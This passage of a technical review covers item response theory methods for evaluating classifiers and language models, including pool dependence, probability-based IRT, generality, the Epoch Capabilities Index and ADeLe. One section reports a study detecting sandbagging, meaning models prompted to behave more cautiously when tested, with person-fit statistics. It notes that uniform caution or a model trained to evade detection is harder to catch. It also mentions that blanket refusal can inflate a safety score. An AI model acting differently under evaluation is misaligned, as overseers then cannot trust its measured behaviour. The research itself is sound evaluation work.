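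Fixing the parameters makes later scores comparable, but the first pool still determines the scale. Hernández-Orallo lists this among the main limitations of classical IRT in his slides for the tutorial *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). He describes the population of AI systems as often too volatile or arbitrary to serve as a reference. A national school population changes slowly and exists independently of the test, whereas a pool of AI systems is whatever a researcher has collected and may be out of date within months.

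Hernández-Orallo's second objection is that the approach is circular, because one system's abilities depend on the abilities of the others. He considers this especially serious in adversarial testing, where benchmark builders look for items that current systems fail. The systems used in the search then affect both which items exist and how difficult they appear. He prefers alternatives that derive difficulty from the features of the task itself.

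A large pool of models can make difficulty estimates very stable, but the estimates still depend on which models are in the pool. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Difficulties estimated separately from two random groups of 500 models had a correlation of 0.992. But both groups came from the same leaderboard of openly available models, and the 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of base family and size. The result shows that 500 models are enough to describe that population, but it is not evidence that the same questions would be hard for a different one, such as the strongest commercial models.

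The classifier experiments had much smaller pools. Jiang and colleagues found that scalable estimation tools could be unreliable when pools were small or abilities were not normally distributed. Their simulations compared marginal maximum likelihood, the method in ltm, with Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural "pseudo-Siamese" estimator. They varied the ability distribution because in real sets of AI models it can be skewed, clustered or multi-peaked.

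Abilities in the 2016 pool are probably non-normal in this way, because the pool combines many variants of the same techniques, which presumably cluster together, with seven artificial classifiers, including two deliberate extremes. Since ltm's marginal method assumes that abilities are normally distributed when it fits the curves, small differences in ability between two classifiers deserve little weight.

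### Probabilities instead of right and wrong answers

Small pools are difficult partly because a right or wrong answer carries so little information. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both receive a 1. Chen and colleagues avoid this in β³-IRT by using the probability itself as the response.

In their model, ability θ and difficulty δ (delta) both lie between 0 and 1. The response of a classifier to an instance follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with the two parameters

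α = (θ/δ)^a and β = ((1 − θ)/(1 − δ))^a

The expected response is α/(α + β). If ability equals difficulty, α and β are both 1 and the expected response is 0.5. For a classifier of ability 0.8 and an instance of difficulty 0.5, a discrimination of 1 gives α = 1.6 and β = 0.4, so the expected response is 0.8. A discrimination of 2 gives α = 2.56 and β = 0.16, and the expected response rises to 0.94.

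Chen and colleagues emphasise that their curves can take shapes that the 2PL can't. The curves are S-shaped when discrimination is above 1 and steepest at the two ends when it is between 0 and 1. These shapes come from the bounded scale. Converting θ and δ to log-odds turns the expected response into exactly the 2PL curve. The real difference from the 2PL is in the data, which record how confident each classifier was.

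The researchers compared nine trained classifiers on the handwritten 3s and 5s. Because a fifth of the test labels were flipped, a classifier that identified every digit correctly would have had an accuracy of 0.80. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and lower is better.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct class | Brier score | Ability |
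|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| AdaBoost | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, has almost the best accuracy and Brier score of the nine classifiers but the lowest ability. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, is far less accurate and has the second-worst Brier score, but its ability matches the random forest's. Across all nine, ability had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the average probability given to the correct class, 0.33 with accuracy and practically zero with the Brier score.

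Chen and colleagues present ability as a new measure of how well classifiers estimate probabilities that takes the difficulty and discrimination of each instance into account. Its close link to the average probability given to the correct class suggests a less favourable reading, because overconfidence can raise that average. If an image has a 70% chance of being a 3, a classifier that reports 0.7 gives the correct class an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that is certain the image is a 3 averages 0.7. AdaBoost's probabilities stayed close to 0.5, which seems to have lowered its ability far more than errors lowered that of Naive Bayes. The flipped labels explain some of the disagreement with the Brier score, which penalises a confident and correct reading of a mislabelled digit, but they don't explain why a classifier with an accuracy of 0.64 ranks so far above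 one with 0.78.

Ability does have one clear advantage over accuracy, which is that wrong test labels affect it less. When Chen and colleagues flipped more and more of the test labels, the abilities stayed nearly constant until half of the labels were wrong. The mechanism that demotes the optimal classifier also explains this stability. Once mislabelled instances have negative discrimination, disagreeing with their labels no longer counts against a classifier.

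β³-IRT does not escape the dependence on the pool, and Lalor and colleagues list Beta models among the methods that have it. The experiment used only 12 respondents in all, three of them artificial, and fitted the model by variational inference. More recently, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) has combined the two kinds of data, so that models that supply probabilities and models that supply only right or wrong answers can share one scale.

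### Generality

IRT describes an item by its difficulty and discrimination but a respondent by ability alone. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed a fourth indicator, generality, as the respondent's counterpart to discrimination. Discrimination is the steepness of an item's curve, and generality is meant to capture the steepness of a respondent's curve, plotted against difficulty. A respondent is general if it succeeds on nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. In their example, a pocket calculator that can't multiply very large numbers still counts as general, unlike one that can multiply only even numbers.

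To calculate generality, they group the items by difficulty, find the variance σ² of the respondent's results within each group, and take

γ = 1 / Σ σₕ²

where the sum runs over the difficulty levels h. A respondent that is perfect up to a certain level and hopeless above it has no variance within any group, so its generality is infinite.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo write that right-or-wrong answers leave no extra freedom for this indicator. This is true of the overall variance, which depends only on the share of correct answers, but not of the formula above. Suppose two classifiers each face ten easy and ten hard instances. The first gets all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong, so its generality is infinite. The second gets half of each group right, so its variance is 0.25 in both groups and its generality is 1/0.5 = 2. Both have an accuracy of 50%, and if all the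 instances had the same discrimination, the 2PL would also give them the same ability. Generality can therefore capture information about difficulty that ability leaves out, even for ordinary classifiers.

The researchers tested whether stronger programs had become more specialised, using about 40 techniques for playing Atari games and 23 programs from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, with 49 games in each case. The correlation between ability and generality was −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition, which reassured them that progress had not significantly reduced generality. The evidence is weak because there were so few programs. For 40 techniques, a correlation of −0.16 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.45 to 0.16, so a moderate loss of generality is still possible.

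Generality also doesn't measure how much a respondent can do. A program that is perfect up to difficulty 2 and one that is perfect up to difficulty 5 both have infinite generality, and so do the optimal and pessimal classifiers, whose results never vary. Generality therefore has to be read alongside ability. Because it relies on estimated difficulties, it too can change when the pool changes.

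## From classifiers to the capabilities of general AI systems

In later work on language models, an item may be a single prompt, a dataset or an entire benchmark. Its difficulty may still be estimated from the results of a pool of respondents, as it was for classifiers, or from a description of what the task requires. Only some of this work builds on the classifier papers.

### Influence and parallel discovery

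IRT was a standard tool of educational testing long before 2015, so a machine learning paper can use it without drawing on the classifier experiments. Lalor, Wu and Yu applied it to language tasks in 2016, the same year as the ECAI paper, using response data from people. By 2019 they were also using "artificial crowds" of programs as respondents. The two groups seem to have reached the idea separately, though Hernández-Orallo later contributed slides to the 2024 tutorial by Lalor and colleagues.

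The clearest descendant of the classifier papers is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, introduced in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). ADeLe keeps the characteristic curve, but the 2026 paper cites the 2019 journal paper as an example of the pool-based approach that ADeLe is meant to replace.

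The other two cases are more loosely connected to the classifier work. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, cite the ECAI paper alongside Lalor's work. Their team included none of the classifier researchers, although one member, Konstantinos Voudouris, had published with Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. Their model is the textbook 2PL, so the citation is weak evidence of influence. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, describe their model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as similar in spirit to IRT. They cite a public health reference for IRT, and their method does not depend on the classifier experiments.

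### Language models as respondents

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. A model scored 1 on a prompt if it gave the response that the benchmark rewards. On HarmBench, where the prompts ask for harmful help, that generally means refusing. On OR-Bench-Hard, where the prompts only look harmful, it means answering. Ability here means a tendency to behave in a certain way, which is quite different from what it meant for classifiers.

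Even 192 respondents are few for so many items, so the largest discrimination estimates are imprecise, as they were in Cassini. To measure the effect, the researchers divided the models into random halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

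To fix this, they added prior distributions that pull extreme item parameters towards ordinary values, which raised the retained shares to 68% and 76%. The 2016 fits had a smaller pool and an extra parameter per item, so their largest discriminations probably warrant similar caution. However, the log-normal prior on discrimination allows only positive values, so the model can't produce the falling curves that exposed wrong labels in Cassini.

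The evidence is mixed on whether discrimination is worth estimating with pools of this size. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured the one-parameter model on seven of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty and point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. Their case is reasonable, although some of that spread must be noise, as their own split-half test shows. There was less support for a guessing parameter, which improved the fit on only one benchmark by the more lenient Akaike criterion and on none by BIC.

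To find out what the benchmarks have in common, the researchers estimated one ability per model on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the results for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks that define them:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard.
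- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is nearly independent of refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Two of the factors rest on only two benchmarks each, and when the team fitted a multidimensional model directly to the items, BIC favoured two dimensions. Either way, a model can raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind, and an average over all eight benchmarks would partly hide this.

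The same fits can shorten a test. In the 2PL, the information that an item gives about a respondent of ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(θ)(1 − P(θ))

An item with a discrimination of 2 gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information when the model has a 50% chance of passing it, but only 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 when the chance is 90%. An adaptive test therefore picks the most informative item at the current estimate of ability, updates the estimate after the response, and picks again. About ten such items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which have 296, 438 and 1,318 usable items. This reduces the number of items to run by 97–99%.

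Most of that saving comes from asking only ten questions, and would be the same if they were chosen at random. Choosing the ten with IRT gave errors 18–34% lower than random selection. With 50 items, random selection did as well as IRT or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the fitted curves to look for sandbagging, where a model changes its behaviour because it is being evaluated. They told models in a system prompt that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on a subset. They then used a person-fit statistic to measure how improbable each response pattern was for a model of that estimated ability. With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models by mistake, the statistic flagged 90% of runs where caution was limited to the model's weakest category of harm and 97% of runs where a trigger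 phrase set it off. It flagged only 35% of runs where the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of these runs.

Person-fit statistics could also flag a record like the optimal classifier's without lowering its estimated ability. But the models in these experiments were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade detection might spread its changes more carefully.

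### Datasets and benchmarks as items

In 2025, Pereira and colleagues, including Prudêncio, took up the idea of treating a whole dataset as one item and applied it to 509 datasets. The Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar for general AI systems, treating entire benchmarks as items and using average scores instead of right and wrong answers.

Its purpose is to compare models that have not taken the same tests. Benchmarks for language models soon become too easy, and developers move on to new ones, so an old model and a new one may share few results or none. Ho and colleagues model the score of model m on benchmark b as

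score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. This is the 2PL curve, whose slope for a single instance reflects how sharply success depends on ability. A benchmark's slope also reflects how varied its questions are, because the average score on a mix of easy and hard questions rises slowly as models improve.

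The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used least squares with a mild penalty on large values, and fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so that benchmark would barely separate the two, while harder ones still could.

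A single capability score per model was more informative than one might expect. Ho and colleagues compared this score with the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model can complete. The score accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some prediction errors were consistent, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Gemini models tending to show the reverse.

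The paper acknowledges that using averages has drawbacks. Splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would double its weight. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, which leaves little evidence of where the curve rises. Averages also can't show which questions have wrong labels, so these errors affect the index undetected. The researchers would prefer results for individual questions, but for many benchmarks nobody has published them.

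Epoch AI keeps the index up to date on a rescaled version of this scale. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

In a technical blog post, the ADeLe Team criticises the index as one-dimensional and as dependent on which models and benchmarks Epoch AI includes. Dependence on the pool is a familiar problem. Fixing WinoGrande at zero keeps the scale from drifting between fits, but new results can still change every other estimate. This may be tolerable for ranking current models, but it matters more for claims about the speed of progress over several years, which need a constant unit.

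### Difficulty from the task itself

Difficulty estimated from classifiers' answers is also unavailable for a new instance, which was the obstacle to choosing a classifier case by case. At AAAI 2022, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues addressed this by training regression models to predict an instance's IRT difficulty from its features, before any classifier has tried it. But the regression models are trained on difficulties estimated from a particular pool of classifiers, so any peculiarities of that pool carry over to the predictions.

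ADeLe defines difficulty without reference to a pool of AI systems. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5+ for one ability, area of knowledge or other source of difficulty. They include logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural sciences, and how unusual or long a task is. A classic test of whether a child understands that someone else holds a false belief might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth score, which is a property of the question, records how hard the answer is to guess, something the guessing parameter failed to capture.

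A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 900 instances, with three people rating each one, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the resulting human ratings, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This shows that the model and the human raters applied the rubrics similarly, though these raters had helped develop the method.

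Adding a new AI system doesn't change the levels, as intended, but they still depend on a human population. As a rule of thumb, roughly one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or one in a thousand at level 4. This spacing relies on informal assumptions about human ability, and Zhou and colleagues leave a proper calibration to future work.

The method derives a model's ability on each scale from a curve much like the classifier characteristic curve, with demand levels on the horizontal axis. For example, to measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences at level 3, it keeps the instances at level 3 on that scale and drops any with a higher demand on another scale. It calculates the share the model gets right, repeats this for each level and fits a falling logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

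For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, this left 3,785 instances and gave an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, calculated without using other models' results. The model's accuracy on those instances was 62%. If someone copied the 699 instances at level 5 into the test 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40%, but the share correct at each level and the ability would stay the same.

The ability estimates are least reliable for strong models. Few instances in the battery reach level 5, and the best of the 15 models still got many of those right, so their success curves fall to 50% only beyond the range of the data. The fit also includes an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation that depends partly on this point. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, got 84% of the battery right,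 and testing later models would require harder instances.

### Predicting new instances

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each language model to predict the probability that the model would succeed on an instance, given the instance's 19 scores. They measured the quality of these predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every instance would give an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

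The average AUROC was 0.84 on new instances of familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the random forest. The forest's probabilities were also close to the observed success rates, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

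This is good evidence that the demand levels capture something real about difficulty. It is less direct evidence for the 18 abilities, because the random forest never uses them. The forest uses thousands of a model's past results to learn which combinations of demands lead to failure. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports that six of the dimensions predict almost as well as all 19, so prediction alone doesn't justify including them all. It also reports that on new benchmarks, the AUROC of the predictions fell most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The drop was 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

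Data cleaning may also have affected the figures. Without a discrimination parameter to identify bad labels, the team filtered instances beforehand. They removed 16% based on GPT-4o's ratings of label accuracy, objectivity and ambiguity, and later removed about 12% of the remainder because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Zhou and colleagues accept that this may bias the selection, and in deployment users will also ask the questions that such filters remove.

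### Items that nobody can solve

A rubric with a top level of 5+ can't rank problems beyond that level, nor can a pool of respondents rank items that they all fail. For such an item, the fit of the 2PL keeps improving as the difficulty b increases, so the responses set no upper limit on b. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that IRT cannot anticipate the difficulty of an unsolved item, and proposes a test whose difficulty comes from how its items are built.

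The items are sequences to continue. Given "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", the respondent must find a rule such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" and apply it. Whoever builds the item starts with the rule, so checking an answer is easy even if finding the rule is very hard. The difficulty is

Kt = min over p of [c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p | t)]

Here t is the visible part of the sequence, and p is a description that makes a reference language model produce the correct continuation. The number of bits needed to specify p is c, which is low if the reference model assigns that description a high probability given the sequence. In the last term, τ is the number of tokens the model generates while working out the continuation. If the best description takes 30 bits to specify and 1,024 tokens to carry out, the difficulty is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. Each extra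 bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the rule.

An item must also have only one reasonable answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails because the rule "the nth letter n times" continues it with c, the rule "one a, then each letter twice" continues it with d, and the two rules are about equally simple. The idea goes back to the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998 and which used a minimal computer instead of a language model. This line of work predates the team's use of IRT and returns to a different theory of difficulty.

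Hernández-Orallo gave the new test to twelve language models, using a reference model with only 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty in bits and the models' performance on it was −0.79, so items with higher calculated difficulty tended to be harder for the models. The pipeline could also certify items well beyond the ability of the strongest model tested, over a range of about 190 bits. The order of difficulty within that range can't be confirmed from performance until some system starts to solve those items.

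Finding the shortest description is intractable, so another language model searches for good candidates. If it misses a shorter one, the item is easier than its score indicates. The number of bits also depends on the reference model, whose training determines which descriptions count as likely. A frozen reference model is a more stable basis than a changing pool because anyone can keep using it, but someone still has to choose it. The models' abilities on the test correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. With twelve models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and the index is itself a pool-based scale.
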